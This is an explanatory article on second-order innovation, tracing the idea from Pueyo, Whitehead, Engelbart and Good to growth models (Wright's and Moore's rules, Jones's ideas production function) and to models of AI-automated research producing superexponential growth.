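# Second-order innovation: could AI that improves the process of innovation make growth faster than exponential?

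## What is second-order innovation?

Second-order innovation is innovation in the process of finding innovations. First-order innovation changes a product or the way it is made, as when an engineer designs an aircraft wing with less drag. Building a better wind tunnel, or writing a program that tests ten thousand wing shapes overnight, is a second-order innovation. These tools don't directly improve any aircraft, but they will probably help engineers find later wing improvements sooner.

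The same innovation can be first-order or second-order, depending on its use. A faster computer is first-order for the company that sells it and second-order for the wing designers who use it to run simulations.

The distinction matters for forecasting because most forecasts of technology extend past rates of improvement, and a change in the process of innovation can change those rates. If AI came to do most of the work of innovation and kept getting better at it, technology might improve faster than any fixed percentage rate would allow. Economists, AI researchers and forecasters disagree about whether and how soon that would happen.

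### Pueyo's claim

The term comes from environmental economics. In *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019), Salvador Pueyo of the University of Barcelona asked whether an economy can keep growing while its energy consumption falls, as advocates of "green growth" expect under the right taxes and tradable permits. He built a model from the record of how costs fall as producers gain experience, and concluded that efficiency normally improves more slowly than production grows, so total energy consumption keeps rising.

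Such a conclusion assumes that innovation will keep following the curves it has followed so far. In section 4.3 of the paper, Pueyo questioned this assumption of his, pointing to the beginnings of an "innovation in the very patterns of innovation", which he also called second-order innovation. His first example was design automation, in which software takes over part of the work of designing a device. His second was evolvable hardware, in which an evolutionary algorithm generates many candidate devices, keeps those that perform best, varies them to make a new batch, and repeats. Pueyo cited Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) for cases in which such algorithms had produced highly effective devices whose workings human engineers did not understand. Design automation can relieve engineers of steps they already know how to do, while an evolutionary search may arrive at designs that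 no engineer would have drawn.

His claim then runs in three steps:

1. Progress in AI, which most experts at the time expected to be substantial "after some decades", will probably make second-order innovation general.
2. When that happens, models fitted to past innovation, his own among them, will stop holding.
3. The way will then be open to "endogenous superexponential innovation": innovation that the economy generates from within, and that speeds up faster than any exponential.

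Some of these steps are better supported than others. The second is plausible if the first holds, because a curve fitted to research done by people is a poor guide to research done by something else. The third is only a possibility, and Pueyo worded it as one. He gave no equation for it, and a changed process of innovation could also produce a faster exponential or a spurt that soon ends. His example of design automation slightly weakens his case. He wrote that it was already disrupting the traditional curves, yet he treated them as the best available description of innovation up to 2019. Scattered cases of second-order innovation can evidently fit within an ordinary trend. The argument therefore depends heavily on the first step, in which AI spreads second-order innovation from a few areas of engineering to innovation in general.

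Pueyo expected faster innovation to cut energy use only until efficiency reached its physical limit, and he feared that people and institutions could not adapt so quickly. In a companion paper, *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019), he treated AI that outperforms people in most respects as both a political and a technical problem.

### Older versions of the idea

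The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead had a similar idea almost a century earlier. In *The Nineteenth Century*, a chapter of *Science and the Modern World* (1925), he ranked "the invention of the method of invention" above everything else that people invented in the nineteenth century, and considered railways, telegraphs and synthetic dyes details by comparison. He considered writing a greater invention than the steam engine, but people took about a thousand years to develop writing, against about a hundred for the steam engine, and when writing became popular nobody was waiting for the next step in technology. In the nineteenth century people began to expect the next step and to work towards it deliberately.

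Whitehead argued that a long stretch of imaginative design lies between a scientific idea and an invention. People learned to cross that gap through a disciplined method of attacking one difficulty after another. He gave most of the credit to the Germans, whose technical schools and universities trained professionals to do this work, so that progress no longer depended on "the occasional genius". Whitehead's second-order innovation was a way of organising and training people, and it did not require a machine.

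Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who pioneered interactive computing, used the idea to advise on where to invest money. *Improving Our Ability to Improve* (Engelbart, 2003), a talk he gave at an IBM symposium, sets out a scheme he had worked on since the 1960s. It divides an organisation's work into A, B and C activities. An aircraft maker's A activity is making aircraft. Its B activity is whatever makes it better at that, such as research and development. C activity improves B activity and corresponds to second-order innovation.

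Engelbart argued for investing in C because returns on B eventually fall off. A gain at C raises the productivity of B, which raises the productivity of A, so the investor earns "a kind of compound return". His examples were the fairly small sum that the US Department of Defense had spent on what became the internet, and the benchmarks and standards that competing companies had developed together to improve the quality of their products. He hoped to solve hard problems through "augmentation", in which computers extend what groups of people can do, rather than through automation, in which computers would do the improving alone. An organisation that relies on augmentation can improve only as fast as its members can learn and confer.

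The British mathematician I. J. Good had already imagined this process happening without people. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments about AI, found the same mechanism in an earlier paper that Good wrote in 1959, and quoted Alan Turing's 1951 expectation that thinking machines would before long "outstrip our feeble powers".

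Good's argument gives a reason to think that a better machine would follow, but it leaves out how much better that machine would be and how long it would take to design, which decide the outcome. Suppose that the first machine designs a successor 10 points better on some scale, the successor designs one 5 points better still, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine improves on its designer, as Good said, but the total gain never reaches 20 points.

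### AI that improves AI

Good's machine is a special case of second-order innovation, in which a system improves itself. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord uses the common name for this, recursive self-improvement, in his mathematical study *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He applies the name broadly, whether people still do almost all the work or AI does all of it, and includes cases where the gains soon fizzle out. His examples include AI that designs better chips, AI that makes training the next model more efficient, and AI that modifies its own harness, the software through which a model uses tools and carries out tasks.

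Second-order innovation need not contain such a loop. A program that finds better wings speeds up aeronautics even if it has no part in writing better programs. Conversely, an AI system that was good only at improving AI would do little for wings until it or a successor could work on aerodynamics. Pueyo's claim was about innovation across the whole economy, since the cost curves he began with describe products of every kind. Ord examines models of AI research, where the loop is easiest to see. A finding about AI research applies to the wider economy only to the extent that better AI also speeds up other research.

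Automating production is also different from second-order innovation, although it too could make economies grow much faster. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) compared machines that can replicate themselves with machines that can improve themselves. They concluded that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate even if nobody automated research. Automating research would bring that rise sooner, but might not be enough to cause it. A jump in economic growth would therefore be weak evidence by itself that anyone had found a better way to innovate.

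### Linear, exponential, superexponential and singular growth

Pueyo's third step depends on the exact meaning of "superexponential", a word people often use loosely for anything that grows very fast. In the table below, four quantities start at 100 and grow by 10% in the first year. The figures in brackets are growth over the previous year.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Superexponential | Singular |
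|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 (10%) | 110 (10%) | 110 (10%) | 110 (10%) |
| 2 | 120 (9%) | 121 (10%) | 132 (20%) | 122 (11%) |
| 3 | 130 (8%) | 133 (10%) | 172 (30%) | 138 (13%) |
| 5 | 150 (7%) | 161 (10%) | 360 (50%) | 183 (17%) |
| 10 | 200 (5%) | 259 (10%) | 6,704 (100%) | 1,100 (100%) |
| 11 | 210 (5%) | 285 (10%) | 14,079 (110%) | no finite value |

Linear growth adds the same amount each year, so its percentage rate falls. Exponential growth adds the same percentage each year, so its doubling time stays the same, at a little over seven years in the table. In superexponential growth, the percentage rate keeps rising. The table's superexponential column continues an example of Ord's, in which some measure of AI grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, but uses years instead of months. Singular growth is superexponential growth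 that reaches infinity at a finite date. The table's singular column is a hyperbola, 1,100 divided by the number of years left until year 11.

The percentage growth rate is a better test of superexponential growth than the size of the yearly increase. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, but its yearly increases still get bigger (10 in the first year of the table, 11 in the second and 12.1 in the third). A quantity whose rate rises above 10% and stays there will eventually overtake anything growing at a steady 10%, however large the other's head start. The same applies at 50% or any other fixed rate, so to overtake every exponential, the quantity's growth rate must eventually rise past every fixed level. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical scale, exponential growth is a straight line and superexponential growth bends upwards.

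A single second-order innovation would normally raise the growth rate for a while and then leave it steady, which does not meet this definition. If a new wind tunnel lets engineers improve wings by 2% a year instead of 1%, the rate doubles and then stays at 2%, so growth is exponential both before and after. For the rate to keep climbing, second-order innovations have to keep arriving, each speeding up a process that earlier ones have already made faster. Unlike a wind tunnel, a general-purpose AI that kept improving might supply them.

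A few years of rising growth rates would not show whether growth was superexponential or singular. In the table, the singular quantity is smaller than the superexponential one from year 2 to year 10, and both double in year 10. A year later, the superexponential quantity has doubled again, while the singular one has no finite value. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real quantity to become infinite. The model must stop describing the world by the date when its quantity becomes infinite.

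Economists often describe different kinds of growth with one equation, dA/dt = kA^p, where A is the level of technology, dA/dt is its rate of increase, k is a constant, and p measures how strongly the present level feeds back into further progress. Growth is linear when p is 0, exponential when p is 1, and intermediate when p is between 0 and 1. Any p above 1 gives singular growth, and the hyperbola in the table is the case p = 2. All superexponential growth in this equation is singular, but other equations allow superexponential growth that isn't. As Ord points out, if dA/dt is proportional to A times its logarithm, growth is superexponential but A stays finite at every date.

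The answer also depends on what is measured. In Ord's example, chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. But an Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a player's strength, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Singular growth is less sensitive to the choice of measure, because when a quantity goes to infinity, its logarithm does too. Other superexponential growth can look exponential, or even linear, after a change of scale. A forecast that innovation will become superexponential is therefore incomplete without a stated measure, such as the number of patents a year, the efficiency of an engine or the amount of computing that a dollar buys.

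## Why do ordinary models of innovation give exponential growth at best?

Pueyo expected AI to invalidate the models that researchers have fitted to past innovation. Some of these models are cost curves, which describe how a product gets cheaper as producers gain experience or as time passes. Others are economists' growth models, which describe how researchers turn effort into new technology. Some cost curves assume exponential progress. The other cost curves and the growth models produce it only while something else, such as production or the number of researchers, also grows exponentially.

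### Wright's rule and Moore's rule

In 1936 Theodore Wright reported that the labour cost of building an aeroplane fell by a steady proportion each time the total number built doubled. Wright's rule generalises this to c = aQ^(−w), where c is unit cost, Q is cumulative production (everything made so far), a is a constant and w is the learning exponent. Wright's figures for labour correspond to w = 1/3, so doubling Q multiplies cost by 2^(−1/3), or about 0.79, a cut of roughly 20%. The cost of raw materials fell by only about 5% per doubling.

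The usual explanation is learning by doing. Each further 20% cut takes as much production as everything that came before it, so a factory with constant output achieves these cuts more and more slowly. If it needs ten years to double its cumulative production, it needs twenty for the next doubling and forty for the one after.

Moore's rule is named after the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. For costs, the rule is c = ae^(−ht), where t is time and h is the rate of decline. Cost falls by the same percentage every year, however much anyone produces. Economists call this kind of progress exogenous because it comes from outside the industry, for example from public research. Progress under Wright's rule is endogenous because the industry's own activity generates it.

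Both kinds probably operate at once, so Nordhaus (2014) combined them as c = aQ^(−w)e^(−ht) in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*.

The two kinds are hard to tell apart in practice. If cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, then Q = Q₀e^(gt), and Wright's rule makes cost proportional to e^(−wgt). This is Moore's rule with h = wg. If production grows by 10% a year and w is 1/3, cost falls by about 3.3% a year, and we cannot tell from the cost record whether experience or the passage of time was responsible. Devendra Sahal pointed out this equivalence in 1979.

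Lower costs can also speed up production, because cheaper goods sell better, and more production lowers costs further. Suppose each 1% cut in price raises sales by ε%. Under Wright's rule, cumulative production Q then follows dQ/dt = kQ^(wε), which is the equation from the previous section with p = wε. With w = 1/3, growth becomes singular only if ε is above 3, and a market that responded so strongly to price cuts would soon run out of buyers.

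### How well the rules forecast

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such rules on 62 technologies, from beer and aluminium to transistors, with records of 10 to 39 years. They used hindcasting, which meant fitting each rule to the data up to some past year, forecasting the later costs, and comparing the forecasts with what happened. Wright's rule did best, with Moore's rule close behind. The two performed similarly because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules.

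Nordhaus's combined rule fitted past data well but made large and erratic forecasting errors, which is a sign of over-fitting. Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. When experience and time rise together, a statistical fit has little basis for separating their effects, and separating them wrongly can make the forecast inaccurate.

Later tests had similar results. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) applied Moore's rule to 53 technologies, treating each cost as a random walk around its own average rate of decline. The method estimated the size of its forecast errors well. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Moore's rule and Wright's rule usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

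The two rules will give different forecasts once production stops growing exponentially, which may soon happen with solar power. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, calculated that at present growth rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so their expansion has to slow before then. Under Moore's rule, the median forecast for the cost of solar electricity in 2050 is about $8 per megawatt-hour. Under Wright's rule, with plausible paths for slower expansion, it is $12 to $15. It is still unclear which rule forecasts better. Evidence from the Second World War, when governments suddenly ordered huge quantities of equipment, indicates that extra demand pushes costs down, as Wright's rule implies. However, a simple exponential trend fitted that period about equally well.

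These tests support the ordinary models as descriptions of the past few decades. They are weaker evidence against Pueyo's claim about the future, because none of the six rules in the 2013 comparison had superexponential improvement built in.

### Pueyo's model of energy use

Pueyo started from Nordhaus's combined rule but measured cost in useful energy, or exergy, instead of money. Exergy is the part of energy that can do work. He imagined a policy that made prices follow energy use, so that firms would try to save energy as they now try to save money. He assumed that they would learn at a similar pace, since they would be improving the same production steps through the same supply chains. There was little direct evidence for this, although other researchers had fitted Wright's rule to the energy use of a few production processes.

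He then added a floor. The laws of thermodynamics require every economic activity to use some energy, however clever its design, so the rule becomes

c = c_f + aQ^(−w)e^(−ht),

where c_f is the minimum energy per unit. Innovation reduces only the part of the cost above c_f.

Money costs can also have floors. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year since 1980, while the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation, have not fallen. If both trends continue, wind power will never cost less than about $35 per megawatt-hour. Unlike a thermodynamic floor, which no invention can remove, this one could fall if someone found a better way to install turbines.

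Pueyo also allowed for a burst of savings just after the policy begins, when firms make improvements that were not worthwhile at the old prices. In a growing economy, this burst soon fades.

Total energy use is energy per unit multiplied by production. If production grows at rate g, cumulative production eventually grows at g too, and learning cuts energy per unit at rate wg. Outside innovation cuts it at a further rate h. While the floor is still far away, total energy use therefore grows at

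g − wg − h = (1 − w)g − h.

When w is below 1, learning alone can never offset growth in production. In Pueyo's example, production grows at 2.5% a year, w = 1/3 and h = 1%, so energy use rises by (2/3 × 2.5%) − 1%, or about 0.67% a year. Energy use would fall only if production grew by less than 1.5% a year.

The floor makes energy use grow faster. Pueyo supposed that physics allows savings of at most 80%, so the floor is 20% of today's energy per unit. In the first five years, the initial burst of savings almost cancels the growth in production, and energy use rises by only 0.8%. Energy use is 16% higher after 25 years and 56% higher after 50, even though each unit by then takes 55% less energy.

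Pueyo next asked how large h must be to keep total energy use constant. Energy per unit would need to fall by 2.5% a year to offset the growth in production. The table applies his formula to the same example, including the initial burst of savings.

| Year | Production (year 0 = 100) | Energy per unit needed (year 0 = 100) | h needed, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1.0% |
| 20 | 165 | 61 | 2.4% |
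| 40 | 272 | 37 | 4.4% |
| 60 | 448 | 22 | 23% |
| 64 | 495 | 20.2 | 265% |

(Because h is a continuously compounded rate, it can exceed 100%.)

The required h rises steeply because less and less of the energy per unit can still be cut. In year 60, energy per unit has to be 22, of which 20 is the floor. To keep the total falling by 2.5% a year, innovators must remove about a quarter of the remaining 2 within a year. At 64.4 years, energy per unit would have to reach the floor, which would take an infinite h. This date depends only on the growth rate and the floor. It is the natural logarithm of 5, about 1.61, divided by 0.025.

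Pueyo interpreted h roughly as the number of outside innovations per unit of time. From about year 23, h would have to grow superexponentially to keep energy use constant. More public money for research could raise h for a while, but he thought this would run into political and economic obstacles well before year 64. Second-order innovation might make h grow fast enough, but only until efficiency reached the floor.

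His equations therefore show how much innovation an economy would need to grow without using more energy, but they don't predict that anyone will supply it. In the example, energy per unit falls at a steady 2.5% a year even while the innovation producing that decline grows superexponentially.

### The evidence that w is below 1

Pueyo's conclusion depends more on w being below 1 than on the exact form of his equation. In the estimates he drew on, w averaged about 1/3 across 108 cases from individual firms, and industry averages for the 62 technologies studied by Nagy and colleagues ranged from 0.27 to 0.47. A review of 331 further analyses, covering energy technologies and other manufacturing, contained no value of 1 or more.

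The main exception is a study of Indian firms, in which many of the 1,938 estimates were above 1. Pueyo argued that these firms were catching up and could cut costs quickly by adopting methods already used elsewhere. Many other estimates in the study were below zero, meaning that costs rose with experience, so factors other than learning probably distorted the results. Pueyo did not consider the study a good guide to whole industries at the technological frontier. That seems reasonable, although he did not test his explanation that the firms were catching up.

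Nordhaus argued that most published values of w are too high, because researchers credit learning with progress that came from outside. He considered values between 0 and 0.5 realistic. If costs follow the combined rule and cumulative production grows at rate g, a researcher who fits Wright's rule alone will find an exponent of w + h/g. With Pueyo's numbers, that is 0.33 + 0.4 = 0.73, more than twice the true value. If cumulative production grew at only 1% a year, the exponent would be 1.33.

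This bias helps Pueyo's case. The inflated exponent w + h/g is below 1 exactly when wg + h is below g, which is the condition for total costs per unit to fall more slowly than production grows. He can therefore rely on the published estimates without knowing how much of the progress came from learning, and the poor forecasting record of Nordhaus's combined rule weakens his argument less than it might seem to. It is uncertain whether energy use per unit would follow the same pattern as money costs.

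### Jones's ideas production function

Cost curves leave out the people who do the research, but growth economists include them. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, sets out a widely used model of this kind in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2022). He begins from the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once. A million workers need a million computers, but someone only has to write the spreadsheet program once. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, which depends on how many people are looking for them.

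The ideas production function describes that search:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The duplication parameter λ measures how much research output rises with the number of researchers. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling them raises progress by only about 41%, because some of them repeat one another's work. The depletion parameter β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of constant size raises technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage growth rate falls. If β is above 1, even the absolute amounts shrink.

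The steady growth rate follows in a few steps:

1. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δL^λ/A^β.
2. This rate stays constant only if L^λ and A^β grow equally fast.
3. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, L^λ grows at λn. If technology grows at rate x, A^β grows at βx.
4. Setting λn equal to βx gives x = λn/β.

Technology's growth rate settles at λn/β. If technology grows faster than that, ideas get harder to find more quickly than new researchers arrive, and growth slows; if it grows more slowly, growth picks up. When λ is 1, β is 3 and the number of researchers grows by 3% a year, technology ends up growing by 1% a year.

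In this model, technology grows exponentially only if the number of researchers does too. If that number stays fixed, the equation becomes dA/dt = kA^p, where p = 1 − β is below 1 whenever β is positive. Technology still improves, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

A single second-order innovation doesn't change this. It raises the growth rate permanently only if β is 0, as in the wind tunnel example in the previous section. When β is positive, the boost fades. Suppose a new research tool doubles δ in the example above, so that growth jumps from 1% to 2% a year. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so half of the extra growth is gone after about 13 or 14 years. Growth eventually returns to 1%, leaving technology about 26% more advanced than it would have been without the tool.

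Better-educated researchers do not remove the need for more of them either. In Jones's example, each year of education makes a researcher 5% more productive. If every researcher studies for 20 years, they are all more productive than untrained people by a constant factor, which raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. Population, by contrast, can grow exponentially because people, like cells, reproduce in proportion to their numbers.

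### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Some earlier growth models assumed that β is 0, which would let a constant number of researchers sustain exponential growth. Bloom, Jones and colleagues tested this assumption in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), using data on the US economy and on particular industries, products and firms. They divided the growth rate of a technology by the effective number of researchers working on it, and called the result research productivity. If β were 0 and λ were 1, research productivity would stay constant.

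Computer chips gave the clearest result. Transistor density kept growing at about 35% a year, but by the end of the period this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. According to the American Economic Association's summary, *A dearth of ideas* (2020), research productivity in chips fell by 6.8% a year, or by half about every ten years. Bloom and colleagues also found declines in agriculture, medicine and the wider economy.

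Jones converted these findings into values of β, taking λ to be 1. The figure for chips can be checked quickly with the formula for steady growth. The number of researchers grew by about 6.8% a year and density by 35%, so β is roughly 6.8/35, or 0.2. For the US economy as a whole β is about 3, and for corn and soybeans it is around 6 or 7.

With these values, firms need about 15% more researchers after each doubling of chip density to keep density growing at the same rate. After each doubling of productivity in the whole economy, it takes eight times as many researchers to keep productivity growing at the same rate. The number of researchers needed for chips rose so quickly because density doubled more than 20 times, even though each doubling added little to the difficulty.

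*Equitable Growth's Must-Read*, a commentary on the work, questioned the use of exponential growth as the baseline. By its count, chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add vastly more transistors than the early ones did, and it is hardly surprising that this takes more people. This is a fair objection to the word "harder", and Jones's equation allows for it. With β at 0.2, each chip researcher adds more transistors than before, although a smaller percentage. But a constant number of researchers would still not sustain exponential growth. For the whole economy, where β is about 3, even the absolute gain per researcher has shrunk.

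*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) made a more serious challenge. It followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years and examined separately the link from research to patents and the link from patents to growth. Patents per unit of research input had risen, and faster growth in a firm's patenting was still associated with faster growth in its labour productivity, to about the same degree as before. But firms' average growth, after accounting for their patents, had declined. If patents are a fair measure of ideas, something other than a shortage of ideas has been holding growth down, and a β of 3 exaggerates how fast ideas run out. But patents differ greatly in value, so their number can rise faster than useful knowledge does.

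The dispute is not settled. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists other explanations for the apparent decline, including faulty measurement and new technologies becoming less disruptive, and notes that these have also been criticized. The evidence that β is above 0 for chips is strong because it comes from measuring the technology directly. The estimate of β for the whole economy is much less certain.

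If Jones's model is roughly right, even the present exponential growth may not last. US income per person has grown by around 2% a year for 150 years, but Jones attributes only about a fifth of US growth since 1950 to population growth. Most of the rest came from longer education, a better match between people's talents and their jobs, and a rising share of people working in research. None of these trends can continue forever, and population growth is slowing. Jones names AI as one possible way to sustain growth, because if machines could replace human researchers, L would no longer depend on the size of the population.

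## How could automating research make growth superexponential?

In Jones's model, population size ultimately limits the number of human researchers, but a company could run more AI researchers by buying computers or making the software more efficient. Making software more efficient is itself a research task, so better technology would let the company run more researchers, who would improve the technology further.

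Such a loop might run entirely within AI software, or it might run through the whole economy, with extra output paying for more machines and more research. The software loop requires AI to replace far fewer kinds of worker, but the economy-wide loop can keep accelerating even if ideas become harder to find quite quickly.

### A loop inside AI software

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) considered AI that can do everything the remote research staff of a leading AI company do, from choosing questions to testing the finished model. They held the amount of computer hardware constant, so all further progress had to come from software, which for them includes network architectures, training methods, data and the tools around a model. They called accelerating progress under these conditions a software intelligence explosion.

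The usual way to model this begins with Jones's ideas production function, dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β). As Ord explains, the modellers let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of research that a given amount of computing can do. The result then takes four steps:

1. Let C be the computing power available for research. Research labour is L = CA, because twice as many chips can run twice as many AI researchers, and so can software that needs half as much computing for each one. Researchers call the product CA effective compute.
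2. Substituting CA for L gives dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β).
3. Collecting the powers of A gives dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β).
4. If C is constant, δC^λ is constant too, and the equation is dA/dt = kA^p with p = 1 + λ − β.

With a fixed human staff, p was 1 − β, which is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find. Automation raises p to 1 − β + λ. Growth is superexponential when p exceeds 1, so λ must be greater than β. Modellers usually express this condition using the returns to research, r = λ/β. Growth is superexponential when r is above 1, exponential when r is 1, and slower than exponential when r is below 1.

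The threshold is at 1 because each doubling of efficiency doubles the research labour that the same chips can supply, but also makes the next ideas harder to find, so keeping up the same percentage growth takes 2^(β/λ) times as much labour. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.8, each doubling raises the labour needed about 2.5 times but the labour supplied only twice, so growth slows. If β is 0.4 instead, the labour needed rises only about 1.6 times, so growth speeds up.

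The table shows three cases, all with λ = 0.6. Efficiency starts at 1 and initially grows at a continuously compounded rate of 0.693 a year, which would double it in one year.

| Year | β = 0.8 (r = 0.75) | β = 0.6 (r = 1) | β = 0.4 (r = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 8 | 15 |
| 5 | 14 | 32 | 367 |
| 7 | 30 | 128 | 44 million |

After a year, ordinary measurement error could still hide the differences between the three cases. By year 5, the doubling time has risen to 1.7 years in the first case and fallen to about 16 weeks in the last, where efficiency reaches infinity at about year 7.2. A fixed staff of human researchers who started at the same speed, with β also at 0.4, would have raised efficiency to only about 9 by year 5.

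The value of r determines whether progress keeps accelerating, but full automation would speed up progress at first whatever the value of r. Eth and Davidson expected that soon after full automation, companies could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers. With λ at 0.6, a hundredfold increase in research labour would immediately make progress about 16 times as fast. If r were below 1, progress would then gradually slow down.

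Computing power is also unlikely to stay constant. If C grows at rate n and r is below 1, the same reasoning as in Jones's model shows that efficiency ends up growing at λn/(β − λ), which is 3n in the first case in the table. A human research staff growing at rate n would sustain growth of only 0.75n, so automation would quadruple the long-run growth rate without making growth superexponential.

### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

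The idea of replacing research labour with computing is older than these models. Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of AI, used it in a 1985 argument that Ord retells in simplified form. Suppose computing speed doubles in two years, and AI can supply all the labour that this takes. Once speed has doubled, the AI researchers also run twice as fast, so they finish the next doubling in one year and the one after that in six months. The total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which stays within four years however many doublings there are.

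This example assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each took 50% more work than the one before, the doublings would last 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.125 years and so on, and the total would be eight years instead of four. If each took twice as much work as the one before, the researchers' added speed would only offset the added work, so every doubling would last two years and growth would be exponential. If each took more than twice as much, progress would slow down. With λ equal to 1, these three cases correspond to r above 1, equal to 1 and below 1.

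The original version was slower, and its result depended on how much was spent. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that the cost of computing would halve every four years while only human computer scientists worked on it. He then supposed that a constant yearly budget was spent on adding AI computer scientists to the human ones. As the combined community grew, computing costs would fall faster, and the same budget would buy more AI scientists each year.

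He tried three budgets. With the largest, which could buy the equivalent of the whole human community in one year at the starting price, the model reached infinity in about 4.5 years. With a tenth of that budget it took about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5. Cutting the budget by 99% lengthened the wait less than fivefold because most of the growth in his equations comes from falling costs rather than the initial purchases.

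Solomonoff guessed that the hardware to match a human brain would cost about $10 million in 1985. At the usual rate of progress, ten thousand such machines would cost $100 million forty years later. If $10 million a year were spent from then on, growth would become infinite in about 11 years. He did not take this literally, and forecast growth of at least a hundredfold over those 11 years.

His model has no term for ideas getting harder to find, so in the notation used here β is 0. But ideas for improving computer chips have become harder to find, although the β of about 0.2 that Jones calculated for chips is low. Ord adds that Moore's law has also needed increasing amounts of capital, and that there are practical limits on how quickly anyone can manufacture a new generation.

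### What L = CA assumes

Most of the disputable assumptions are in step 1 of the derivation. Ord points out that defining labour as CA means counting only AI labour. This requires AI to be able to do every task that research needs, because if an essential task still required people, additional copies would eventually sit idle until people finished it.

It also assumes that quantity can substitute for quality. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objected that if this were true, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model separates efficiency, which is how much research a unit of computing produces on tasks AI can do, from capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do.

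The single test r > 1 then becomes two, one for AI's efficiency and one for its capability, and growth accelerates indefinitely only if AI passes both. If efficiency improves quickly but capability does not, the tasks that still need people slow the research. If capability improves quickly but efficiency does not, a fixed amount of computing has to cover more and more tasks. In Tadepalli's model, AI never automates every research task, but growth can still be superexponential if the share left to people shrinks fast enough.

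L = CA might understate the effect. Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion" because A measures how efficiently AI can do research, not how intelligent it is. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making each researcher more intelligent and presumably would whenever that helped more. Solomonoff thought that multiplying a machine's computing power by n would multiply its scientific output by much more than n, since the parts of one machine can exchange ideas far more fully than separate scientists can.

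Holding C constant is conservative if companies keep buying chips. But AI researchers use computing power to run experiments as well as to think, and the derivation, like Tadepalli's model, counts only the thinking. If the number of experiments could not grow with the number of researchers, a very large AI workforce would accomplish less than the equation implies.

Finally, the equation keeps λ and β constant while A rises by a factor of hundreds or millions. All the evidence on these parameters comes from a much narrower range, and from research done mostly by people. In the table, lowering β from 0.6 to 0.4 was enough to multiply the result after five years by more than ten.

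### A loop through investment

In the wider economy, which Pueyo's claim concerned, AI could set up another loop, in which extra output pays for more workers.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) base the main argument of *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* on the fact that labour is the one major input an economy cannot expand by reinvesting its output. A richer country can buy more machines, but its population does not grow as a result. If AI could do people's work, investment could add digital workers just as it adds machines, and labour would become what economists call accumulable.

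Erdil and Besiroglu wrote output as Y = AK^d, where A is the level of technology and K is everything investment can expand, including digital workers. The exponent d measures returns to scale. If d is 1 and technology stays the same, doubling K doubles output. Many economists expect d to be about 1 because a second copy of every factory, with the same workers and machines, should produce as much as the first.

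A numerical example shows how growth accelerates:

1. Suppose that investment and spending on research both grow by 10% a year, and so does K.
2. In Jones's model, technology settles at r times the growth rate of research. Erdil and Besiroglu took r to be 0.32 for the US economy, using estimates by Bloom and colleagues, so technology grows by 3.2% a year.
3. If d is 1, output grows by about 10% + 3.2%, or 13.2% a year.
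4. Output is now growing faster than investment and research spending. If the economy reinvests a constant share of it, their growth rate rises above 10%, and output accelerates again.

Growth is superexponential whenever r + d exceeds 1. With r at 0.32, any d above 0.68 is enough. This condition on r is much easier to meet than the one in the software loop, because the economy can buy additional researchers as well as gain them through better technology. In the software loop, hardware was fixed, so better technology was the only source of additional researchers and r itself had to exceed 1.

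The same formula explains why investment does not already make growth superexponential. Elsewhere in the paper, Erdil and Besiroglu give labour an exponent of 0.7 and capital 0.3. If investment can expand only capital, d is 0.3 and r + d is 0.62, even if we generously assume that research grows along with spending.

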